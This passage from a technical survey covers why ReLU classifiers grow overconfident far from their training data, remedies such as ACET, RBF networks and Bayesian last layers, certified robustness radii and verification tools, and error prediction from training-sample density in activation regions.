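Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. With T = 10, the confidence at s = 2 in the example falls from 0.9999 to 0.71. But A's lead, now (6s − 3)/10, still grows linearly with s, and at s = 20 the confidence is 0.99999. For any fixed T, the confidence still approaches 1 as s grows, and a larger T only means that this happens further from the data.

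Refusing to answer when confidence is below a threshold also fails, because the network's confidence on these inputs is very high. The activation pattern does not help measure the distance either, since it stops changing once the ray reaches its last region.

### Images lie in a bounded box

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, so valid images cannot be arbitrarily far apart, and the theorem does not apply to them directly.

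Hein and colleagues measured how much an input must be scaled up before a network becomes confident. They generated images of uniform random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that gave a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 28.1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They then cut off values above 1 to make the images valid again, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. After scaling by 8.1, the cutoff sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so most of these images must have been nearly blank.

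Some inputs, such as time, have no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a disease score from a brain scan and a time. In its experiments on synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting behaviour only a few years beyond the time points available to the model.

### Training for low confidence on noise

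One remedy is to add noise images to the training set and penalize high confidence on them. Hein and colleagues tried two versions, CEDA and ACET. CEDA uses the noise images unchanged. ACET first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as it can, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, and then penalizes the confidence on the altered image. The table shows the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10.

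| Images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. ACET brought confidence almost down to that level even on altered noise, and its test error was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for standard training. It also lowered confidence on images of house numbers, which were not used in training. It made no difference to confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10.

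ACET offers no guarantee, because it still produces a ReLU network, to which the theorem applies. In the scaling test, ACET raised the median scaling factor from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15 on MNIST but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Half of the scaled images for SVHN still had a confidence above 95% after projection into the box.

### Models whose confidence falls with distance

Not every classifier has this problem. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the N training points x_1, …, x_N:

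f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where the sum runs over l from 1 to N. Far from every training point all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training point and α the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their weights. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

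r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)).

With two classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.5 is enough.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, gave ReLU classifiers a similar guarantee by adding density models. They fit one mixture of Gaussians to the training data and another to a large collection of unrelated images. Let q be the first density divided by the second, with the second weighted by how common unfamiliar inputs are assumed to be. The final class probabilities are a weighted average of the network's softmax output and the uniform distribution, with weights q/(1 + q) and 1/(1 + q). For M classes, the confidence can therefore never exceed

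(1 + Mq) / (M(1 + q)),

whatever the ReLU network outputs. With ten classes and q = 0.011, the limit is 11%.

The guarantee requires every Gaussian in the second mixture to be wider than every Gaussian in the first. The density of the training data then falls faster with distance, so q tends to zero and the confidence tends to 1/M. The predicted class does not change. The formula also gives an upper limit on the confidence throughout a ball of inputs. Meinke and Hein searched such balls around noise images for points of high confidence, and every other detection method they tried failed on at least one dataset.

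But Gaussian mixtures are crude models of images. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, point out that the method gives no guarantee for unfamiliar images close to the training data. They replace the mixtures with a second ReLU network that estimates the probability that an input is familiar, and they force all the weights in its last layer to be negative. The ReLU outputs feeding that layer cannot be negative, so the estimate falls toward zero along every ray except those on which none of these outputs grows. The researchers also train this network so that they can prove limits on the confidence near unfamiliar images.

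The ray argument can support a density model. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts the responses of single cells, reuses a proof for a model that measures density in the output space of a ReLU network. On the last region, that output goes to infinity if V has independent rows, so the density falls to zero and the model assigns little evidence to its prediction.

### An extra class that grows faster

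*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's values, with positive weights. Along a ray, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to s, while this one grows with s², so the extra class eventually has the largest logit. This would not happen on region 000 of the small network, because all the hidden units are off there and their squares are zero.

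Their experiments tested detectors separately on images far from the training data and on realistic images. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it wrongly accepted. The far-away images were noise multiplied by 10,000. The realistic test averaged results over six sets of unfamiliar images, including some synthetic noise. These are the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

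| Method | Far-away noise wrongly accepted | Other unfamiliar images wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Low confidence enforced on auxiliary images | 100% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian mixture on hidden features | 0% | 38.0% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The Gaussian mixture was perfect on distant inputs but mediocre on the other images. The ordinary extra class did best on those images, even though it had no guarantee for distant inputs. A proof about distant inputs is therefore poor evidence that a method will recognize the unfamiliar images a user is likely to encounter. Both extra-class methods were also trained on 300,000 auxiliary images, which probably explains most of their success on the other images.

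Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalization also prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1 far from the training data, though confidence can still be high there. Layer normalization keeps the logits bounded by rescaling the values in a layer separately for each input. Batch normalization does not bound the logits, because after training it applies the same rescaling to every input.

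### Uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed networks with two classes and Gaussian weights. If the lead of one class has mean m and variance v, averaging has roughly the same effect as replacing the lead with

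m / √(1 + πv/8).

On the last region, m grows in proportion to s and v in proportion to s², so the ratio levels off and the confidence approaches a limit below 1. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to produce this limit.

In the small network, A's lead is h1 − h2 + h3 − 1. Suppose the weights of the three hidden units in this formula are independent Gaussians with means 1, −1 and 1 and variance 1. Along multiples of (3, 1), the mean lead is still 6s − 3, and its variance is (3s)² + s² + (4s − 2)². The confidence is now 0.76 at s = 1 and 0.83 at s = 2. It still rises with distance, but only towards a limit of 0.87. A larger weight variance lowers both this limit and the confidence on familiar inputs.

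The experiments show the same trade-off. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network to separate two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on noise multiplied by 100. Modeling uncertainty in the last layer reduced average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the minimum of 50%, but it also reduced average confidence on real test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. Temperature scaling only reduced confidence on the noise to 97.6%.

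The proof covers only two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method lowered the confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network to 17.4%. On MNIST, confidence stayed at 99.9%, and the AUROC for telling noise from digits was 0.096, far worse than chance. A more computationally demanding version, with uncertainty in every layer, reached an AUROC of 0.973. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well on such inputs, but the last-layer result on MNIST contradicts this.

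*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) adds infinitely many features to the model to correct the remaining overconfidence. Rashid and colleagues object that this extension addresses only inputs far from the training data, and that detecting nearby ones is an afterthought.

### Uncertainty measures that stop changing

Averaging several networks does not make their uncertainty track distance from the training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove that four common measures of uncertainty settle to fixed values when a single feature of an input, such as one measurement in a patient's record, grows without limit. The measures are the largest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the mutual information between the prediction and the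 weights. The result holds for ensembles of separately trained networks and for dropout, which switches off random units to produce varied predictions. The proof assumes that V has no zero entries on the last region of any of the networks.

An ensemble's prediction can settle at a fixed value far from the training data without being confident. Suppose that each of five networks becomes certain of its own answer far away, and four choose A while one chooses B. The average probability of A then stays near 0.8 however far the input moves. An ensemble can therefore flag distant inputs only in directions where its members disagree. In Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional experiments, an ensemble trained to have more varied members had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty.

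### Finding the unbounded regions

Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for whether an input's region is unbounded. Write the region's inequalities as W x ≤ c, with one row of W for each hidden unit. The region is bounded exactly when two conditions hold:

- no direction u other than zero satisfies W u = 0, and
- some list of numbers y, all at least 1, satisfies Wᵀy = 0.

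One can move forever in a direction u without leaving the region only if W u has no positive entries. If a suitable y exists, the weighted sum y·(W u) is zero. Because every entry of y is positive and no entry of W u is positive, every entry of W u must be zero. By the first condition, u must then be zero.

For the triangle 110, the rows of W are (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). They add up to zero, so y = (1, 1, 1) works and the triangle is bounded. For region 000, the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No sum of these rows with positive weights is zero, so the region is unbounded.

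A single linear program finds y or shows that none exists, so the test takes much less computation than finding all the faces. If the network has fewer hidden units than inputs, the first condition always fails and every region is unbounded.

An unbounded region is a poor warning sign on its own. The small network's six unbounded regions contain inputs at every distance from the origin, and in Gaines and Bi's two classifiers, regions with training data were unbounded more often than regions without it. Whether a region is bounded matters even less for images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so the part of any region that contains valid images is bounded.

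### Distance from the convex hull of the training data

Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, compares an input directly with the training data. The comparison uses the values in the last hidden layer, which are the features from which the network computes its logits. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. The measure combines four distances in feature space:

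- d_H, from the input to the nearest convex hull of a class's training examples,
- d_g, from the input to the nearest training example,
- d_f, from the input to the nearest decision boundary, and
- d_c, the difference between the distances to the two nearest hulls.

The ambiguity is

((d_H + ε)(d_g + ε) / (d_f d_c))^α,

where ε and α are positive constants. It is high for inputs far from the training data, near a decision boundary or about equally close to two classes.

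Yousefzadeh also proves that the softmax confidence can be low only near a decision boundary. Let ρ be the smallest distance between any two rows of the last layer's weight matrix. At a distance of at least δ from every decision boundary in feature space, a classifier with n classes has a confidence of at least

exp(δρ) / (exp(δρ) + n − 1).

For a vision transformer with ten classes and ρ = 0.876, a distance of 5.07 guarantees 90% confidence, whether or not there is training data nearby. The theorem would be sharper but false if ρ were replaced with the distance between the rows of the predicted class and the class with the nearest boundary, because a third class with a slightly more distant boundary can have a larger logit.

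A simpler form of the measure, (d_H + ε)/d_f raised to the power α, has the same weakness as the uncertainty measures above. On the last region of a ReLU network, the features normally move away in a straight line, so both distances grow in proportion to s and their ratio levels off. The full measure, however, keeps growing because d_g also increases while d_c stays bounded. Its usefulness is unproven. According to the abstract, it detects a considerable portion of a model's mistakes, but the results section contains only a note that the results will follow.

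Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, question whether distance should lower confidence at all. On a synthetic problem with a known rule, a model that had recovered the rule could settle 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Ensembles of ordinary networks were confidently wrong on those queries, and distance-based scores ranked those queries as the most uncertain. This warning was justified for an ordinary classifier, which has only fitted its data, but it would have led the user of a model with the right rule to reject correct answers.

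## How large a safety margin does a linear region guarantee?

A linear region guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within a certain distance of the input, and computing that distance takes little more than a forward pass. Croce and colleagues derived the guarantee from the distance to the nearest wall of the region and the distance to the nearest point where the region's affine function would predict another class. The smaller of the two is always a safe radius, and sometimes it is the exact distance to the nearest change of class. With ordinary training, the safe radius is usually too small to be useful. Special training and a search of neighbouring regions can enlarge it, but even a large radius shows only that the prediction is stable.

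### The two distances

The size of a change to an input depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows every pixel to change by two of its 255 brightness steps. The Euclidean formula for the region distance extends to any norm ℓp. With v_j·x + a_j as the value of hidden unit j before its ReLU, it becomes

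d_B(x) = min over j of |v_j·x + a_j| / ‖v_j‖_q,  where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values. By Hölder's inequality, a change δ to the input alters v_j·x by at most ‖v_j‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and some change of each size reaches this limit. The ratio is therefore the size, in the ℓp norm, of the smallest change that brings the unit's value to zero.

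The local decision distance, d_D, applies the same idea to the logits. Let c be the predicted class, f_k the logit of class k, and r_k the row of the region's matrix V that belongs to class k. Then

d_D(x) = min over s ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖r_c − r_s‖_q.

Each term in the minimum is the lead of class c over another class s, divided by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. If r_c and r_s are equal, the lead is constant within the region, so the minimum excludes class s.

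The theorem has two cases:

- If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the exact distance to the nearest change of class.
- If d_B < d_D, the class cannot change within d_B, so d_B is a certified radius. The true distance may be larger.

Every point closer to x than d_B lies in the same region as x, where the network computes a single affine function. Under that function, the predicted class has the highest score at every distance below d_D. So every point closer to x than both distances has the same predicted class as x. The affine function has a tie at distance d_D. If d_D ≤ d_B, the tie lies inside the region or on its boundary, where the network matches the affine function, so the network has the same tie. If d_D is larger, the tie may lie outside the region, where a different formula applies.

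The network with seven regions gives an example of each case. On region 111, A leads B by 2x1 − 3, and r_A − r_B = (2, 0), which has length 2. At (3, 1) the lead is 3, so d_D = 1.5. The nearest wall is x2 = 0, so d_B = 1, and the theorem certifies a Euclidean radius of 1. At (2, 2) the lead is 1, so d_D = 0.5. The nearest wall, x1 + x2 = 2, is 1.41 away, farther than the tie at (1.5, 2), so the distance of 0.5 is exact. In the ℓ∞ norm that wall is 1 away from (2, 2), because lowering both inputs by 1 reaches it at (1, 1).

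### Training networks to have larger margins

Croce and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, the maximum margin regularizer, that pushes both kinds of boundary away from each training point:

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

The constants γ_B and γ_D set the distances beyond which the penalty stops. Here d_D measures the lead of the true class, so it is negative when the network is wrong. With both constants equal to 2, the point (3, 1) has a penalty of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 if its label is A. If its label is B, d_D becomes −1.5 and the penalty rises to 0.5 + 1.75 = 2.25. In practice, training averaged the penalty over several of the nearest walls, so that each step moved more of them.

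Both terms matter. Croce and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with and without the term for d_B. Attacks changed the class at about the same average distance, 1.18 with the term and 1.15 without it. But a separate proof method could guarantee an average distance of 0.68 with the term and only 0.13 without it. Moving the region walls therefore made the network's stability much easier to prove.

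The next table shows how often d_D gave the exact Euclidean distance on test images, for networks trained with and without the regularizer.

| Data and network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, regularized | Exact distances, ordinary | Exact distances, regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 12.27% | 11.15% | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 11.28% | 12.82% | 0.14% | 94.86% |
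| Traffic signs, convolutional | 6.73% | 7.40% | 0% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 9.61% | 10.22% | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 1.59% | 1.51% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The figure of 99.97% may be slightly too high, because elsewhere the paper counts 12,596 exact distances among 12,630 test images, which is 99.73%. The success also did not carry over to the other datasets or to the convolutional network, which was the most accurate of the three on traffic signs. On MNIST, the theorem guaranteed an average radius of 0.22 for the regularized one-layer network, although the separate proof method guaranteed 0.69. The wall of the region usually came well before any change of class. (d_B counts every wall, including walls where the affine function hardly changes.)

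Exact distances also help check attacks. An attack gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest change of class, since a better attack might find a nearer change. On the traffic signs with known distances, the Carlini–Wagner attack, then considered among the best, overestimated the distance by at least 10% for 18.5% of the test images. It also took 16,327 seconds, compared with 1,701 for the region method.

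The regularizer also helped other verification methods. Croce and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver on 1,000 MNIST images, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and a limit of two minutes per image. The solver uses a 0-or-1 variable for each unit that might switch. For an ordinary convolutional network it ran for almost 2,000 minutes, so it must have reached the limit on nearly every image. For regularized networks it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images. When the region's boundaries are far from an image, few units can switch within the radius, so the solver has few cases to check.

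The regularizer sometimes made networks much less accurate. In convolutional networks trained for ℓ∞ stability, it raised the test error from 7.1% to 13.3% on traffic signs and from 24.6% to 34.6% on CIFAR-10.

### Searching the neighbouring regions

If d_B is smaller than d_D, a search can continue in the region on the other side of the nearest wall. Croce and colleagues did this for up to five neighbouring regions. The average guarantee rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for the one-layer MNIST network and from 0.30 to 0.41 for the Fashion-MNIST one.

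Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, continue the search until they find the exact distance to the decision boundary. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps a queue of faces ordered by distance from the input and always takes the nearest one. If that face separates two regions, GeoCert adds the faces of the region behind it. If the face is part of the decision boundary, the search ends, and the distance to that face is the exact distance. At every step, the distance to the nearest face in the queue is a certified radius, so a user can stop early and still have a valid guarantee.

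From (3, 1) in the small network, the search first crosses x2 = 0 at distance 1 and enters region 101, where the network always predicts A. The next three faces all meet at the point (2, 0), at distance 1.41, and lead into regions 110 and 100. The next nearest face is the piece of decision boundary at x1 = 1.5, in the original region. The certified radius therefore grows from 1 to 1.41 and then to 1.5, which is exact. d_D already gave this value, but proving it correct required searching four of the seven regions.

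GeoCert depends on how the regions fit together. Jordan and colleagues prove that wherever two regions meet, they share a complete face, so the outer boundary of any group of regions consists of whole faces. Without this structure, the outer boundary of overlapping polyhedra can have exponentially many pieces.

GeoCert is slow because finding the Euclidean distance to a face, rather than to the whole hyperplane containing it, requires a quadratic program. Jordan and colleagues compared it with a mixed-integer solver on networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. With 40 hidden units, GeoCert took 22 seconds per image on average and the solver took 6. With 70 units, they took 4.8 and 4.0 seconds. On a network with 60 units in three layers, neither finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had proved larger radii than the solver by then.

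*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) avoids the quadratic programs by measuring the distance to the whole hyperplane, as the formula for d_B does. This takes little more than a dot product, which graphics processors can compute for many regions at once. The method checks whether the class can change within a chosen radius, but it sometimes returns "unknown" because the nearest point on a decision hyperplane can lie outside the region to which that hyperplane belongs.

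For a radius of 1.2 around (3, 1), the method visits regions 111 and 101, finds no decision hyperplane within that distance and certifies the radius. For a radius of 1.45, it also visits region 110, where the two classes tie on the line x1 − x2 = 1. The method returns "unknown" because this line passes within 0.71 of (3, 1). However, the nearest point on the line, (2.5, 1.5), lies in region 111, where the class is still A, and the class cannot change within 1.5 of (3, 1).

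Fromherz and colleagues gave each method two minutes per image to check a Euclidean radius of 0.25. The table shows the median time and the number of images, out of 100, that each method left undecided. They trained the MNIST networks on attacked images and the Fashion-MNIST networks with the maximum margin regularizer.

| Network | Projections: time | Projections: undecided | GeoCert: time | GeoCert: undecided |
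|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 0.012 s | 5 | 11 s | 9 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 units | 7.4 s | 40 | over 120 s | 80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 units | 0.025 s | 5 | 55 s | 41 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 units | 0.057 s | 7 | over 120 s | 50 |

The projection method's performance depends less on the number of units than on the number of region boundaries near the input. It performed far worse on a network with 180 units trained on adversarial images than on one with 2,000 units trained to keep region boundaries away from inputs.

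### Certification in 2026

Deciding whether the class can change within a given radius is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. The leading tools now check many linear regions at once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Such a tool computes upper and lower limits on the logits that hold for every input within the radius. If the limits are too loose to decide whether the class can change, the tool picks a unit that might switch and treats its on and off cases separately. Fixing every unit would leave a single linear region, so a case with only some units fixed can cover a large group of regions, which the tool divides only when necessary.

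One set of problems in the competition came from six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. For each network, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proves that the class cannot change within the radius. These are the results for the standard-width networks.

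| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

For comparison, the best regularized CIFAR-10 network of Croce and colleagues had a certified accuracy of about 46% at 2/255. Using a radius of 8/255, still a faint change to a picture, greatly reduces accuracy. Larger networks can also be harder to certify. A wider version of the first network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3% and its timeouts rose to 14.3%.

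The competition's networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 units to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, so a network's size alone is a poor guide to how much a tool can prove about it. The transformers had only two or three layers, and the tools had to check them at a radius of 1/255.

Another approach limits how quickly the logits can change anywhere. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that the predicted class is then safe within a Euclidean radius of

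(lead over the second class) / (√2 L).

This resembles d_D, but the slope limit holds everywhere, so region walls don't matter. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on L. In the small network these constants are √3 and √2, so L is at most 2.45. The certified radius at (3, 1) is then 0.87, which is below both d_B and the exact distance of 1.5.

In deep networks with ordinary training, the product is usually so large that the guaranteed margin is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build networks whose layers cannot stretch distances and train them to have large leads. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07, whereas a Lipschitz-limited network had a certified radius of about 0.24. The size of the lead therefore doesn't indicate stability unless one also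 knows the slope.

The largest certified networks are Lipschitz networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. These guarantees are available only for networks designed to provide them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

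Software can also certify something false. The theorems hold for exact real numbers, but computers round numbers and programs have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a widely used certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample, including the winner, which did so once.

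### Stable answers that are wrong

A certified radius, like the regions, does not depend on the true label. If the correct answer at (3, 1) were B, the certified radius would still be 1. Certified accuracy does account for correctness, but computing it requires labels, so it is useful for evaluating a network on a test set but not for assessing a single new prediction.

Fromherz and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with heavy regularization. Their method certified 86 of 100 answers at a Euclidean radius of 0.1, of which 27 were correct and 59 were wrong. Training had made the network very stable but less accurate.

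A large margin might still make a correct answer more likely. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, tested this with four networks trained on ten classes of traffic signs. They used a bound-propagation verifier to find which of 4,800 test images it could certify at increasing ℓ∞ radii. At a small radius, rejecting uncertified answers removed about 75% of the wrong answers and only about 11% of the correct ones. In one example, wrong answers fell from 8% to 2% of all images, and correct ones fell from 90% to 80%.

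The radius separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.88, depending on the network, so it is informative about correctness. Franco and colleagues did not report a comparison with softmax confidence for this test. The two scores may largely overlap, because the gap between the logits is the numerator of d_D and also determines softmax confidence when there are two classes. The comparison is all the more important because Kalita and Singh found that softmax confidence beat a different stability score on clean images.

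Rotating or scaling the images also made the margin worse at detecting errors. For the network trained on attacked images, random rotations of up to 30 degrees lowered the accuracy from 91% to 72% and the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.77. Random scaling lowered them to 39% and 0.54, so the margin was almost useless for finding errors on the scaled images, where the network made the most errors.

### Certified margins as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

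Certified radii tend to grow far from the training data. Franco and colleagues prove a version of this by extending Hein and colleagues' ray argument. In almost every direction, the distance to the walls of the ray's last region grows in proportion to the distance from the origin, as does the lead. At the point s(3, 1) in the small network, d_B = s and d_D = 3s − 1.5 for all s ≥ 1, so the certified radius is s whether or not any training data is nearby.

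A certified radius can be large even where confidence is low. At (−1000, −1000), in region 000, the confidence is only 0.73, but the certified radius is 1,000.

Pixel values are bounded, so Franco and colleagues also tested realistic images. They treated a large certified ℓ∞ radius as a sign of a familiar input and compared this measure with standard detectors, including the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The table gives AUROCs for some of their convolutional networks. Because the verifier was slow, they ran it on only the first 1,000 test images but ran the other detectors on all of them.

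| Familiar data and training | Unfamiliar images | Certified radius | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | Japanese characters | 0.871 | 0.855 | 0.920 |
| MNIST, ordinary | Clothing | 0.783 | 0.857 | 0.919 |
| Traffic signs, trained on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.738 |
| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10 | 0.189 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
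| Traffic signs, outlier exposure | House numbers | 0.342 | 0.977 | 0.973 |

The certified radius was a fair detector of unfamiliar images on MNIST but close to chance on traffic signs for the network trained on attacked images. Outlier exposure trains a network to give low confidence on a collection of unrelated images. With this training, softmax confidence was an almost perfect detector, but the certified radius was much worse than chance because the verifier certified unfamiliar images more readily than familiar ones.

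The formula for d_D may explain this. Outlier exposure makes the logits nearly equal on unfamiliar images, so the lead is small. If the logits are also nearly flat there, the slope is small too, and dividing a small lead by an even smaller slope gives a large distance. Franco and colleagues also suggest that the training makes gradients more stable around unfamiliar images. Reversing the score would turn 0.189 into 0.811, but a user would have to know in advance whether to reverse it, because doing so on MNIST would make the score much worse. Franco and colleagues recommend using certificates together with a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs.

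## Does training data in nearby regions predict which answers are wrong?

Training data in nearby regions helps predict which answers are wrong, but in the main test it worked only about as well as a simple score computed from the softmax output. It was somewhat better than that score at picking out unfamiliar images. In *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) scored each prediction by how many training examples have similar activation patterns and how many of those examples the network misclassified. Unlike a certified radius, this score takes labels into account. They derived it from an error bound, but the bound gives little support for using the score this way.

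### An error rate for every region

The simplest way to use the labels would be to measure an error rate in each region separately. Suppose that N_i training examples fall in region i and that the network gets some share of them wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far this share is likely to be from the region's true error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

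true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(2/δ) / (2N_i)).

With δ = 0.1, the second term is 0.12 for a region with 100 examples and 1.22 for a region with one. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound for a region with one example is true but useless. For a region with no examples, the observed error is undefined and the second term is infinite.

In deep networks, almost every region contains one training example or none. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, counted the regions that training images occupy in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In almost every case, the count was close to the number of images, so nearly every image had a region to itself. On MNIST, many images shared regions only when the network was very narrow. Ji and colleagues note that test inputs to deep networks overwhelmingly land in regions that contain no training example.

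He et al. also found that images of the same class tend to have patterns that differ in few positions, which suggests that similar patterns could fill the gap. They classified MNIST digits by a vote among the training images with the most similar patterns, using only the on/off bits of five convolutional networks, and reached accuracies between 98.6% and 99.5%.

### Counting examples from similar regions

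Ji and colleagues let every training example count towards every region, with a weight that falls as the patterns become less alike. They justify this by pointing out that the affine functions of different regions share weights, so errors in one region are some evidence about another. The weight between regions g and h is

k(g, h) = exp(−D(g, h)² / (2ρ²)),

where D is the Hamming distance between their patterns and the width ρ sets how quickly the weight falls. Let g_n be the region of the n-th training example. The density of region h is

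P(h) = Σ_n k(h, g_n) / Σ_l Σ_n k(h_l, g_n),

where l runs over all regions, so that the densities sum to 1. A region without any training examples still has a positive density, which is higher if its pattern resembles those of many examples.

The observed error is replaced by a smoothed error,

E(h) = (1/N) Σ_n r_n k(h, g_n) / w(g_n),  where w(g) = Σ_l P(h_l) k(g, h_l).

N is the number of training examples, and r_n is 1 if the network misclassifies example n and 0 otherwise. Dividing by w makes the average of E over all regions, weighted by P, equal to the ordinary training error.

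The theorem states that, for any region h and with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected smoothed error ≤ E(h) + (1/P(h)) √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

The expected value is an average over hypothetical training sets. Each has the same number of examples in every region as the real training set, and the examples in each region come from the same distribution as the real ones.

Fixing the number of examples in each region makes all the weights and densities constant. E(h) is then a sum of N independent terms in which only the errors r_n vary. The sum w(g_n) contains the term P(h) k(h, g_n), so the ratio k(h, g_n)/w(g_n) is at most 1/P(h), and each of the N terms lies between 0 and 1/(N P(h)). By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that E(h) differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most

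2 exp(−2N ε² P(h)²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the second term of the bound.

### Ten training points and three bits

Suppose that, in the network with seven regions, eight training points lie in region 111 and two in region 110, the width ρ is 1, and δ is 0.1. The weights for Hamming distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then 1, 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011.

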